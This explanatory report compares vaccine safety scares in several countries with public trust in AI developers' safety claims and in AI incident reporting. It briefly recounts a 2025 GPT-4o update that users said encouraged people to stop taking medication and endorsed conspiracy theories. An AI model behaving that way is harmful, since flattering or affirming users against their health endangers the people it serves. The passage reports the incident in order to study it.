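# Vaccine scares and public trust in AI safety claims: what the comparison shows about losing and rebuilding trust

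## What are vaccine hesitancy and AI safety claims, and why compare them?

Vaccine hesitancy is delaying, refusing or doubting vaccination when it is available. An AI safety claim is a company's public statement that an artificial intelligence system it built is acceptably safe, together with the supporting tests or arguments. The two are comparable because most people cannot check the evidence from a vaccine trial or a laboratory's chatbot tests themselves, so they go by who vouches for the product and what they have heard go wrong.

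Several countries have had vaccine safety scares, periods of public alarm in which people blame a vaccine, rightly or wrongly, for illness or death. In some of these scares, vaccination fell steeply even though extensive data showed the vaccine was safe. If the public responds the same way to AI incidents (publicly known events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did), good safety statistics will do little to protect trust in a developer after a bad accident, and correcting false claims will not be enough to restore it.

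### Vaccine hesitancy and the 5C model

The standard definition of vaccine hesitancy comes from the World Health Organization's Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), which was worried by reports of reluctant parents in both rich and poor countries. The SAGE Working Group on Vaccine Hesitancy (2014) defined hesitancy as "delay in acceptance or refusal of vaccines despite availability of vaccine services". The group warned against inferring hesitancy from coverage, the share of an eligible group that has received a vaccine, because coverage can be low simply where a clinic has run out of vaccine. It placed hesitancy on a range between full acceptance and outright refusal, and held that it varies with time, place and vaccine.

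Critics objected that this definition describes a behaviour, so it misses the parent who agonises for weeks and then vaccinates on schedule. In *Beyond confidence*, Betsch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) took this gap as one reason to measure the states of mind behind the decision instead. The SAGE group had explained hesitancy by three factors: confidence, complacency and convenience. Betsch and colleagues renamed convenience and added two more factors to form the 5C model.

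Confidence is trust in the vaccine, in the health services that deliver it and in the motives of the officials who recommend it. Complacency is the feeling that the disease poses little threat, which grows when a successful vaccine makes the disease rare. Constraints are barriers such as cost, distance or lack of time. Calculation is the habit of searching widely for information before deciding. Betsch and colleagues expected this habit to make vaccination less likely, because the longer a parent searches, the more anti-vaccine material the parent will find. Collective responsibility is the willingness to get vaccinated to protect other people, who benefit because a disease spreads poorly through a population that is mostly immune.

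Betsch and colleagues built a questionnaire on the five factors and tested it on nearly 2,800 people in Germany and the United States. It was consistently among the best at predicting who had received a particular vaccine when compared with six older questionnaires, but it accounted for only 20% to 40% of the variation. The researchers measured attitudes and vaccination at the same time, so the results do not establish which came first.

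A safety scare mainly affects confidence, which is also the closest parallel between vaccines and AI. *Measuring Vaccine Confidence* (Larson, Schulz and colleagues, 2015) divided confidence into trust in the product, the provider and the policy-maker. For AI, these are the model, the company or employer that provides it, and the government that decides whether to regulate it.

Vaccination coverage can improve even after confidence falls, as it did in Australia. *Vaccination hesitancy in the antenatal period* (Corben and Leask, 2018) reports that the proportion of Australian parents who strongly supported immunisation fell from 86.1% in 2001 to 64.8% in 2009–10, yet later national reports showed coverage steadily improving. The survey by Larson and colleagues suggests this can happen because many hesitant parents do not go on to refuse. Of 196 British parents of young children, 48 had hesitated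 over a vaccine, but only 13 of those 48 refused it. In Georgia, where a suspected adverse event after a hepatitis B vaccination had caused public alarm in 2002, 21 of 35 hesitant parents refused. The numbers are small, but the share of hesitant parents who refuse varies widely between places.

Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, to the UK Parliament, Sander van der Linden and colleagues put British parents' trust in childhood vaccines at 84%, but also reported that the share with concerns about those vaccines had risen from roughly 20% to 30% in a few years. A poll that shows falling trust in AI is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that people will stop using it.

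### Adverse events, background rates and denominators

An adverse event is any harm that follows a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it, while an adverse reaction is a harm the vaccine caused. A child who has a seizure the day after a vaccination has suffered an adverse event. To judge whether it was a reaction, investigators need the background rate, which is how often children of that age have seizures anyway.

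Suppose a country vaccinates one million infants, and an illness affects one infant in 10,000 each month with or without the vaccine (the background rate). About 100 families will then see their infant fall ill within a month of the injection by coincidence. If doctors count 150 cases instead, the extra 50 suggest a possible reaction in one infant out of every 20,000. The million doses are the denominator, the number of uses out of which harms are counted. Without the denominator and the background rate, nobody can tell from 100 cases or 150 whether the vaccine is dangerous. Aggregate safety data give the number of harms across a whole exposed population alongside the number exposed.

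Human error can also cause harm when the vaccine itself is sound. In Samoa in 2018, two children died after a vial of MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) was prepared incorrectly, according to History of Vaccines' *Historical vaccine associated incidents*.

Trials are too small to reveal very rare reactions, so health agencies continue to monitor vaccines after approval, in two main ways. One is to collect spontaneous reports of illness after vaccination. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration do this through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. *Private Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Extracting Vaccine Adverse Event Mentions* (2021) describes how each report names the vaccine, lists the events that followed and includes a written account. These reports arrive quickly and can reveal problems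 nobody had thought to look for, but many record coincidences, so analysts treat an unusual number of reports as a reason to investigate, not as proof. The other method is to link vaccination records to medical records across a large population. Unlike spontaneous reports, linked records show how many people were vaccinated, so researchers can compare how often an illness occurs in people with and without the vaccine, or in the weeks just after a dose and at other times.

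### What an AI safety claim consists of

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google issue their own safety claims, usually on the day they release a model. The simplest part of a claim is published test results, such as how often the model refuses to help someone build a weapon. A system card is a report released with the model that presents those results and describes the safeguards and known faults. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

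Outside evaluators and government institutes also test some models, but the developer usually decides what the public gets to read. A vaccine manufacturer, by contrast, must satisfy a regulator before it can sell anything. There is also much less evidence behind an AI safety claim than behind a routine childhood vaccine.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a willingness to accept some risk in the belief that another party will act competently and in good faith. Trustworthiness is whether that party deserves the trust. In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) drew on research about organisations to name the qualities by which people judge trustworthiness: ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability. People can trust too little or too much. A false scare lowers trust in a vaccine that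 is as safe as it was before, and a careless company may be highly trusted until its first serious accident. Raising trust is worthwhile only where the product or company deserves it.

Reliance is dependence in practice, and people can rely on something they barely trust. Toreini and colleagues observed that people may use an AI service they do not fully trust if they feel they have no alternative. *Between map and maze*, a review of trust in healthcare AI, reports an argument by DeCamp and Tilburt that because an AI system is not human, people can only rely on it and should not trust it at all. On that view, if people trust anyone, it should be the companies and officials behind the system.

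### Who has made the comparison

Writers on AI were citing vaccine scares by 2019. Toreini and colleagues listed the MMR scare, along with thalidomide and mad cow disease, among the controversies that commentators blamed for a "crisis of trust in science" in Britain around 2000. Institutions responded by trying to explain the science better. Toreini and colleagues called that approach widely discredited, because people judge what experts tell them against their own values and experience. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) instead compared AI with genetically modified food and nanotechnology, because the public also depends on experts to judge the risks of those technologies.

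Others have borrowed methods from vaccine monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called adverse event reporting a critical first step towards judging AI regulation by data, and cited VAERS as one of its precedents. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, set out what such a system would need. Members of the public would report harms from a specific AI system, an administrator would look for patterns across the reports, and some patterns would trigger action.

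Dai and colleagues open with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Users complained online that the new version encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that people post on social media only about the failures that they think will interest others. Existing databases of AI incidents have a related weakness, since they mostly collect news stories about any AI system. Such a database can show roughly how often the press reports a type of failure, but not the rate of harm per use.

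Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, made the comparison most fully as a claim about public trust in a July 2026 Project Syndicate column, which The Manila Times carried. Woods noted that 64% of Americans called vaccination "extremely important" in 2001 and only 40% did in 2024. Woods attributed the decline more to falling trust in institutions than to new scientific evidence, since many sceptics believe that drug companies put profit before safety and that industry has captured the regulators. Woods saw similar suspicions forming about AI and concluded that technology companies should help governments build effective regulation instead of undermining it.

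The argument is plausible, but the figures measure belief, and behaviour has changed much less. *Trump’s disinformation on vaccines* (2026), a post on the health-information forum HIFA, reports that US measles vaccination coverage fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. The belief and coverage figures span different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the vaccine example supports a forecast about what people think of AI better than one about how much they use it.

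A month later, the medical journal The BMJ took up the theme in *Trust, in vaccines and AI, is earned only with evidence* (2026). An executive order that President Trump signed on August 10, 2026 prompted the article. The order aims to revise the childhood vaccination schedule and split the MMR vaccine into separate shots, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health* (2026). The BMJ described the evidence for vaccines as robust, but quoted experts who still expect the order to reduce trust in vaccines. Evidence may be necessary to earn trust, but by the journal's own account it is not enough to keep it.

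In the newsletter essay *Easy problems*, Requarth compared a panel on AI in dentistry with a public event about vaccines. Requarth thought the speakers at both retreated to a problem they knew how to solve, whether better guidelines for using AI or better facts about vaccines, and left aside the incentives and values that people were reacting to. Trust in the CDC fell from over 80% in 2019 to 44% by January 2022. Requarth attributed part of the fall to people correctly sensing that value judgements lay behind advice the agency presented as pure science.

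The summary of the University of Queensland project *Understanding the factors that influence consumer trust in AI-driven healthcare technologies* also predicts that the dynamics of vaccine hesitancy will re-emerge as AI enters health care, but the research to test this hypothesis has still to be done. Woods and Requarth argue by analogy, and neither tests whether AI incidents change public opinion as vaccine scares did.

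### Four predictions

An analogy is testable only if it could turn out wrong. The vaccine record, carried over to AI, yields four predictions.

1. Trust drops sharply after a vivid event. The SAGE group warned that a death following vaccination, if badly managed, can trigger hesitancy "locally and at a distance". Polls taken before and after a widely reported AI incident should show a distinct fall. A slow rise in worry that was already under way would not count.

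2. The drop is out of proportion to the data. Trust should follow the story and pay little attention to the rate of harm. Testing this takes a denominator, such as miles driven by driverless cars, and for many AI products nobody outside the company has one.

3. The damage spreads to similar products. Researchers call this spillover. If it occurs, one developer's failure should cost its competitors trust as well, including those whose systems had no part in the incident.

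4. Recovery takes years and needs more than corrected facts. MMR coverage in England did not return to its level before the 1998 scare until 2014, by the account of Larson and colleagues, and only after years of opinion surveys and work with local communities. If trust in an AI developer recovered within months of a clear technical explanation, the prediction would fail.

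## How far did vaccination fall after scares that proved unfounded?

Vaccination fell by 12 percentage points in England after the MMR scare of 1998, and by more than 80 points in Colombia after a scare over the HPV vaccine in 2014. Researchers later cleared both vaccines of the harm that parents feared. Other false alarms led to falls of intermediate size, some within a year and some over several years. Government action explains part of the difference, because some of the steepest falls came after officials suspended a vaccine or stopped recommending it.

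### MMR in England

On 28 February 1998 The Lancet published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors about 12 children with developmental problems. The parents of eight of them linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine. These 12 cases could not show that the vaccine was the cause, because about nine in ten English children had received it, so about nine in ten children with any unrelated disorder would have received it too. The journalist Brian Deer recounts in *Three Wakefield attacks that hit UK parents’ confidence in MMR* that Wakefield nonetheless used a televised press conference to advise parents to refuse MMR and choose single vaccines.

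MMR coverage in England fell from 91.8% before the scare to a low of 79.9%, according to *The impact of a vaccine scare on parental views, trust and information* (King and Leask, 2017). It fell by about three percentage points in the three years after the paper that started the scare, and by more than seven in the next three, according to annual figures that the government gave the UK Parliament. These figures record the share of children who had had MMR by their second birthday. That share had already slipped from 91.5% in 1996–97 to 90.8% in 1997–98, among children who were due for the injection before the paper came out. It fell to 88.3% in 1998–99 and hardly moved for two years, then dropped to 84.1% in 2001–02, 81.8% in 2002–03 and 79.9% in 2003–04.

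The steeper part of the fall coincided with new publicity. In January 2001 Wakefield published a general attack on MMR in a journal with a circulation of 350, and by Deer's account Wakefield's company made sure some journalists gave it heavy coverage. That December, Wakefield's supporters claimed that the prime minister's son, Leo Blair, had not had the vaccine. The Blairs first declined to comment and later denied the claim, according to The Independent's *Timeline*.

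Researchers at Cardiff University analysed 561 newspaper, radio and television stories from January to September 2002. More than half appeared between 28 January and 28 February. The Independent's *Media accused of stirring up fears over MMR* reports that over two-thirds of the stories focused on the possible link with autism. Only half the television reports and under a third of the broadsheet reports set this against the bulk of evidence that the MMR vaccine was safe.

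Annual figures cannot separate the effect of press coverage from that of other events in those years, but a local comparison helps. After the South Wales Evening Post ran a three-month campaign questioning MMR, uptake in the newspaper's area fell significantly compared with the local average, according to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*.

The MMR decline therefore fits poorly with the prediction that trust drops sharply after a vivid event. The vaccination figures lag, because children whose parents refuse the vaccine at 12 months are not counted until age two. Even allowing for that, the decline looks more like the result of repeated bursts of publicity than of one event.

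In February 2004 Deer reported in The Sunday Times that the Legal Aid Board, which paid for litigation with public money, had funded the research, and that many of the children studied were litigants. A month later, ten of the paper's 13 authors withdrew its interpretation. Vaccine uptake rose to 81% in 2004–05, which HSCIC's *NHS Immunisation Statistics, England* (2005) called the first yearly increase since 1995–96.

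The Lancet did not retract the paper until 2 February 2010, when its editors wrote that "several elements" of it were incorrect, as Science News' *Journal retracts flawed study linking MMR vaccine and autism* reports. The BMJ later called the paper "an elaborate fraud". Several large studies have found no link between MMR and autism. One, published in 2019, followed 657,461 Danish children and found no link even among those at high risk of autism, according to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*.

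When coverage was lowest, 20% of English children had not had the MMR vaccine by the age of two, up from about 8%. One person with measles can infect nine out of ten close contacts who lack immunity. In 2006, Britain recorded its first measles death in 14 years. *Measles resurgence in England* describes several outbreaks between 2000 and 2013, largely among children who had missed vaccination during the scare. Cases rose steeply in 2013 among adolescents whose parents had refused the vaccine at least ten years earlier. By then, coverage among two-year-olds had reached a record 92.3%, according to the government news story *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013).

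### Whooping cough vaccine in Britain and Japan

Vaccination in Britain had fallen much further in the 1970s, after a scare over the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine. Children usually received it as part of DTP, a combined vaccine that also protects against diphtheria and tetanus. In January 1974, doctors at Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London described 35 children, treated over 11 years, who had shown signs of serious neurological illness soon after the injection. Prabhu (2025), in *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*, notes that the doctors knew some coincidences were bound to occur, since almost every infant has several vaccinations. Twelve of the children had shown signs of vulnerability, such as convulsions, before the injection. The doctors still concluded that the vaccine was probably to blame.

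Newspapers and television took up the story, and parents who blamed the vaccine for their children's disabilities formed a campaign group. Vaccination coverage fell from about 80% to 30% by 1978, and to as little as 9% in some areas. The health authorities never withdrew the vaccine, but doctors were divided. Gordon Stewart, a prominent public health academic, argued that its small benefit did not outweigh its danger. In a 1977 survey in The Times, 47 of 97 general practitioners said they would not recommend the vaccine unless a parent asked for it.

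Three epidemics followed. The first, from 1977 to 1979, brought more than 102,500 reported cases and killed an estimated 36 children, most of them babies. King and Leask count more than 300,000 cases and 70 deaths, probably including the later epidemics.

Researchers took about 15 years to settle whether the vaccine damages the brain. The first large study, the National Childhood Encephalopathy Study of 1976 to 1979, suggested that very occasionally it did. The study compared 1,000 children hospitalized with diseases of the central nervous system to a matched group of children. Only 35 of the 1,000 had received the vaccine in the seven days before falling ill. The researchers estimated one case of acute encephalopathy, a sudden and serious brain illness, for every 110,000 doses, and one case of lasting damage for every 310,000.

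A re-analysis of the same data and three large controlled studies then found no evidence that the vaccine caused permanent neurological illness. In 1990 an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association called "pertussis vaccine encephalopathy" a myth. A 2006 study drawing on more than two million children also found no increased risk of encephalopathy. The vaccine did often cause fever, and in rare cases the fever was high enough to cause a convulsion. Such a convulsion would frighten any parent, but on this evidence it does no lasting harm.

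The scare was therefore judged unfounded only later. A mother who refused the vaccine in 1976 overestimated the risk, but researchers had not yet produced most of the reassuring data. The MMR and HPV scares are better tests of whether people disregard such data.

In Japan, newspapers were already reporting neurological reactions to DTP when two children died shortly after the injection, in December 1974 and January 1975. The government suspended the vaccine and brought it back in April 1975, with the first dose delayed until the age of two. *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998) reports that coverage of infants fell from nearly 80% in 1974 to 10% in 1976. Most of these infants were now too young for the vaccine under the official schedule, so the fall is a poor measure of parents' trust. Whooping cough rose from 393 cases and no deaths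 in 1974 to more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979.

Gangarosa and colleagues compared countries that had kept DTP coverage high (Hungary, Poland, the former East Germany and the United States) with eight others, including Britain, Japan and Sweden, where opposition to the vaccine had affected the programme. The reported incidence of whooping cough was 10 to 100 times lower in the countries that kept coverage high. In Sweden, paediatricians lost confidence in the vaccine, and coverage fell from 90% in 1974 to 12% in 1979, when the country stopped using it. Sweden then reported more than 10,000 cases a year, and its incidence was more than 100 times that of neighbouring Norway.

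Reporting standards differed between countries, as Gangarosa and colleagues acknowledge, but gaps of this size are strong evidence that the vaccine worked and that the disease returned where people stopped using it. The comparison is much weaker evidence about scares, because the countries were grouped partly by outcome. The United States counts as a success although it also had a scare. A 1982 television programme, "Vaccine Roulette", helped set off a wave of lawsuits, and some manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. Yet 90% to 95% of American children had had DTP by the time they started school, which Gangarosa and colleagues attribute partly to laws requiring vaccination for school entry. West Germany is in the other group although low coverage was normal there and did not fall further. It was about 11% both for children born in 1976 and for those born in 1983.

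### HPV vaccine in Denmark, Ireland, Japan and Colombia

The HPV vaccine protects against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. Denmark added it to the childhood programme in 2009, and about 95% of eligible girls had at least one dose. In April 2013 the newspaper Politiken ran a story about a girl whose parents blamed the vaccine for her headaches, dizziness and tiredness. Similar articles followed, and uptake dipped before recovering in late 2014. On 26 March 2015, TV2 broadcast the documentary "The Vaccinated Girls – Sick and Abandoned" to 466,000 viewers, nearly a tenth of the population aged 12 and over.

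Hansen and Schmidtblaicher (2019), in *A Dynamic Model of Vaccine Compliance*, used weekly vaccination records to estimate what share of girls would end up vaccinated if each week's behaviour continued. Adjusted for age and season, the estimate fell from about 95% just before the broadcast to just over 30% soon after.

They also counted negative articles about the vaccine, finding 140 in 2014 and 1,329 in 2015. They searched a media database for items containing "HPV" and the Danish word for "side effect", and used further keywords to screen out positive and irrelevant stories. Most of the remaining articles accurately reported suspected side effects or the fall in vaccination, and only a few were plainly false. Some of the 1,329 were therefore a result of the fall and could not have started it. 2014 was also a quiet year, so the 2015 count was nine times the previous year's but only three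 times the 415 found in 2013.

Even so, the publicity probably mattered. Uptake held steady in Norway and Sweden, where no such documentary had aired. Within Denmark, it fell less among immigrants, who presumably followed Danish news less closely. Danish reports of suspected side effects rose from 17 per 10,000 doses in 2014 to 153 in 2015, while Norway's rate hardly changed. Monthly figures show that the surge came after the broadcast. TV2 later acknowledged that the documentary had contributed to the decline.

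Suppli, Hansen and colleagues (2018) were more cautious in *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark*. They found no significant correlation between media coverage and vaccination before July 2013, and a correlation of −0.52 afterwards, which would account for only about a quarter of the variation. They also noted that the chair of the Danish parliament's health committee was expressing great concern about the vaccine's safety in the same period. According to *Stronger responders*, the decline was steeper in high-income municipalities than in low-income ones, so poor access to doctors is an unlikely explanation.

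Hansen, Schmidtblaicher and Brewer (2020), in *Resilience of HPV vaccine uptake in Denmark*, estimated how many girls missed HPV vaccination. They applied the vaccination pattern of girls born from 1997 to 1999 to every later birth year and compared the result with the doses girls actually received. The gap passed 36,000 girls by May 2017 and narrowed to around 26,000 by February 2019. They calculated that the missed doses might eventually lead to 180 cases of cervical cancer and 45 deaths.

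The gap narrowed because many families had only put the decision off. Among girls born in 2003, 30% started the vaccine in the year they turned 12, compared with 75% of those born in 1999 or 2000. By early 2019, 80% of the 2003 group had started it. Measuring coverage during a scare overstates the lasting loss because it doesn't separate delays from refusals.

The Danish documentary also reached viewers in Ireland, where coverage had been above 85% for five years. Ellingson, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, describe how Irish parent groups began claiming in 2015, mainly on social media, that the vaccine caused serious long-term illness. The health service did not use social media, so it did not answer them there. In December 2015 an Irish channel showed its own documentary, which included many segments from the Danish one. By Hansen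 and Schmidtblaicher's figures, coverage fell from 89.7% in the year group vaccinated before the broadcast to 55.8% in the next.

In Japan, 70% to 80% of girls in the target group had received the HPV vaccine when the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported in March 2013 on a teenager who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after her injection. A victims' group formed the same month, with support from politicians, doctors and lawyers. The government's review committee examined the cases in May and found no sign of a safety problem. In June, just after a World Health Organization committee had affirmed that the vaccine was safe, the Japanese committee suspended the official recommendation anyway. Girls could still have the vaccine, but the state no longer encouraged it, and coverage fell below 1% within a year. The recommendation did not return until 2022. Modelling studies cited by Ellingson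 and colleagues estimate that the fall in vaccination will eventually lead to 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer.

Colombia's scare began in January 2014, when a schoolgirl in Carmen de Bolívar, a small town near the Caribbean coast, reported shortness of breath and repeated fainting. Other girls developed the same symptoms, and a rumour spread that the HPV vaccine was the cause. The rumour may have started with a naturalist physician whom dissatisfied parents had consulted. More girls fell ill as journalists and public figures arrived, until the total passed 500. In February 2015 the national health institute concluded that the symptoms were psychological in origin. This is known as mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group without a physical cause. By then, vaccination coverage had already collapsed. Ellingson and colleagues describe a fall from 98%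 to 14% in their text, but their table gives a low of 6% in 2016.

### The falls compared

| Vaccine and country | Trigger | Coverage before | Lowest coverage | Years from trigger to low point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR, England | Wakefield's paper, February 1998 | 91.8% | 79.9% (2003–04) | 5 to 6 | King and Leask |
| Whooping cough, Britain | Report on 35 children, January 1974 | About 80% | 30% (1978) | 4 | Prabhu |
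| Whooping cough, Japan | Two deaths, December 1974 and January 1975 | Nearly 80% | 10% of infants (1976) | 1 to 2 | Gangarosa and colleagues |
| HPV, Denmark | Critical press stories, 2013; documentary, March 2015 | About 95% | 47% (2016) | 3 from the first stories, 1 from the documentary | Ellingson and colleagues |
| HPV, Ireland | Parent groups and documentary, 2015 | Above 85% | 55% (2016) | 1 | Ellingson and colleagues |
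| HPV, Japan | Newspaper story, March 2013 | 70–80% | 0% (2015) | 2, with most of the fall in the first | Ellingson and colleagues |
| HPV, Colombia | Illness among schoolgirls, 2014 | Above 90% | 6% (2016) | 2 | Ellingson and colleagues |

Countries measure coverage at different ages and in different ways, so small differences in the table mean little. The two Japanese rows also need to be read separately, because the government changed the schedule or dropped its recommendation, and the figures reflect that decision as well as parents' choices. England, Britain in the 1970s, Denmark and Ireland better show how the public responds while officials keep recommending a vaccine. In those cases, coverage fell by between 12 and 50 percentage points. Colombia shows that it can fall by more than 50.

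### How often does a scare cause a fall?

That table leaves out scares that did not change vaccination, so it cannot show how common they are. The research has the same problem. To learn how programmes recover, Ellingson and colleagues looked for countries where an HPV vaccine scare had disrupted coverage. They excluded the United Kingdom because its scare had not disrupted coverage, and Romania and Côte d'Ivoire for lack of documentation.

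They also studied Brazil, India and Mongolia, which are not in the table. In Brazil, vaccination fell sharply only in the state of Acre, while São Paulo had a similar cluster of illness but no lasting drop. India suspended a trial project in 2010 after four girls died, though investigators later attributed the deaths to poisoning, drowning and fever. Mongolia halted its pilot programme in 2012. The selection included only countries that had suffered some disruption, so the study can examine how programmes recover but not how often scares disrupt them. The case histories also come from experts involved in the vaccination programmes and rely partly on their memories. These experts may see journalists' faults more easily than their own.

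Noel Brewer, a co-author of both the Danish and the seven-country studies, has said that when coverage drops a long way, "it's almost always because there's an unproven vaccine safety scare", according to Technology Networks' *Correcting vaccine misinformation is no easy task*. That may well be true, but it doesn't mean that most scares cause large falls. If ten of 100 scares led to large falls and a supply shortage caused one more, scares would account for ten of the 11 large falls, even though the other 90 scares had no such effect.

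The total number of scares is missing, so we can't tell how often a scare lowers vaccination. To find that rate, a researcher would have to list scares by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as including every suspected vaccine injury that reached the national news in a given decade, and then check what happened to coverage after each. A fair test of whether AI incidents damage trust also has to start with a list that includes incidents after which opinion did not change.

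Scares that don't reduce vaccination are easy to overlook. Ellingson and colleagues name ten countries that had an HPV vaccine scare, and the United States is not among them. Yet in December 2013 the American talk show "Katie" featured emotional stories from people who said the HPV vaccine had injured them, much as the Danish documentary did 15 months later. Other news outlets attacked the programme the day it aired, and its host, Katie Couric, apologised within a week. Hansen and Schmidtblaicher suggest that this response may have averted a decline like Denmark's, though we cannot tell from one episode whether American parents would have kept vaccinating anyway.

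## What happened when a vaccine really did cause harm?

AI incidents are usually real failures, so cases in which a vaccine did cause harm may be a better guide to them than false alarms. In the United States, most parents of young schoolchildren accepted polio vaccination within months of a 1955 manufacturing failure that paralysed about 200 people. In the Philippines, by contrast, the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21% after the maker of a dengue vaccine announced in 2017 that the vaccine put some children at risk. Yet the dengue vaccine probably prevented far more severe illness than it caused.

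### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

In April 1955, the month the first polio vaccine was released, 84% of Americans told Gallup that they planned to have their child vaccinated, according to Marist Poll's *A Vaccine and a Vial*. The vaccine should have contained only killed virus, but Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, had left live virus in some batches.

The usual figures for the harm done by Cutter's polio vaccine, given for instance in *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden*, are 40,000 cases of polio, 200 children paralysed and 10 dead. The number of mild cases is an estimate, and *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005) puts it at 70,000. Government epidemiologists counted only the cases that doctors reported. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall) lists 204 by late October, of which 158 involved paralysis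 and 11 were fatal. Of the 204 patients, 79 had received the vaccine themselves, and the other 125 were relatives of vaccinated children or people in their communities. About 401,000 children had received the vaccine, according to TIME's *Cutter Verdict*, so there was roughly one reported case for every 2,000 children vaccinated.

Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, about two weeks after the launch, when investigators knew of only six cases. The Public Health Service set up a national surveillance programme the next day. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination, including with other companies' vaccines, and on 13 May the government began releasing batches under stricter safety standards. A Public Health Service report that summer faulted both Cutter's vaccine and the service's own safety tests. PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years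 Ago* reports that the health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health both stepped down.

The best evidence on how parents reacted comes from a survey reported in NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956), which was already being prepared when the news broke. Interviewers questioned 2,379 American adults between June and August 1955. A third mentioned, without prompting, that some of the vaccine had been faulty. Even so, only 17% of parents cited doubts or fears about the vaccine as a reason they didn't expect their child to get it that year, and only about half of those seemed to have lost faith in it altogether. The share citing doubts or fears was 20% among parents interviewed by 18 June, and it declined steadily over the summer.

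Children aged six to nine were first in line for the vaccine. Among their parents, 59% of those interviewed before 17 July said that a child had already had it or would have it that year, compared with 72% of those interviewed later. Part of the rise may be due to the later interviews including more people from large cities. The 72% is lower than Gallup's 84%, but this does not show a fall, because the questions differed and many parents who did not expect a vaccination blamed the vaccine shortage or their child's age.

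Vaccination then grew fast. Doctors gave more than 70 million doses in 1956, and by that summer at least two-thirds of children aged five to nine had received one or more, according to Nathanson, Hall and colleagues in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1956*. The blog post *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021) reports that only 1% to 2% of respondents disapproved of the vaccine in a January 1957 Gallup poll.

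Some later accounts describe a stronger public reaction. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, a retrospective on the government's investigators, recalls a public panic, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* says that vaccination rates dropped significantly across the world. Some drop was inevitable while governments held back supplies. For the United States, the 1955 survey and the dose counts are better evidence than recollection, and they suggest that the alarm faded within months.

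### Dengvaxia in the Philippines, 2017

Dengue is an occasionally fatal viral disease spread by mosquitoes. In April 2016 the Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that a new analysis of its trials had found that the vaccine protected children who had already had dengue but could make a later infection more severe in children who had not. The government suspended the programme in December and banned the vaccine in February 2019, according to Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*.

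By the time of the suspension, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose. In *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) assumed that 15% of the vaccinated children, about 125,000, had never had dengue, and applied the risks found in the trials. On these estimates, for every 100 cases of severe dengue that these 830,000 children would have had over five years without vaccination, the vaccine would prevent 79 and cause eight new ones, leaving 29. The exact numbers are uncertain because severe dengue was so rare among never-infected children of this age in the trials that the data were compatible with a twelvefold increase in risk or with none.

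Researchers had surveyed Filipinos' confidence in vaccines in general in 2015, before the dengue vaccination programme began. Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, repeated the survey with 1,500 people in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are effective fell from 82% to 22%. *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* also reports these figures.

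The fall is smaller, from 97.3% to 65.2%, if the count includes Filipinos who agreed less strongly that vaccines are safe. Many had moved from strong to weaker agreement.

Confidence in vaccines had partly recovered in the Philippines by 2019, though belief in their importance recovered more than belief in their safety. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) combined six Philippine surveys in a statistical model and estimated that strong agreement that vaccines are safe was still 23 percentage points lower in December 2019 than in November 2015. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 40. The Philippines ranked among the top ten countries for vaccine confidence in 2015 but no higher than 70th in 2019.

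The effect on behaviour is harder to judge. Coverage of the first measles dose fell from 80% to 69% between 2017 and 2018, about as much as MMR coverage fell in England over five or six years. *Mapping routine measles vaccination in low- and middle-income countries* attributes the drop to both a national shortage of measles vaccine and distrust that had spread from Dengvaxia, and nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the scare.

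### The Changsheng scandal in China, 2018

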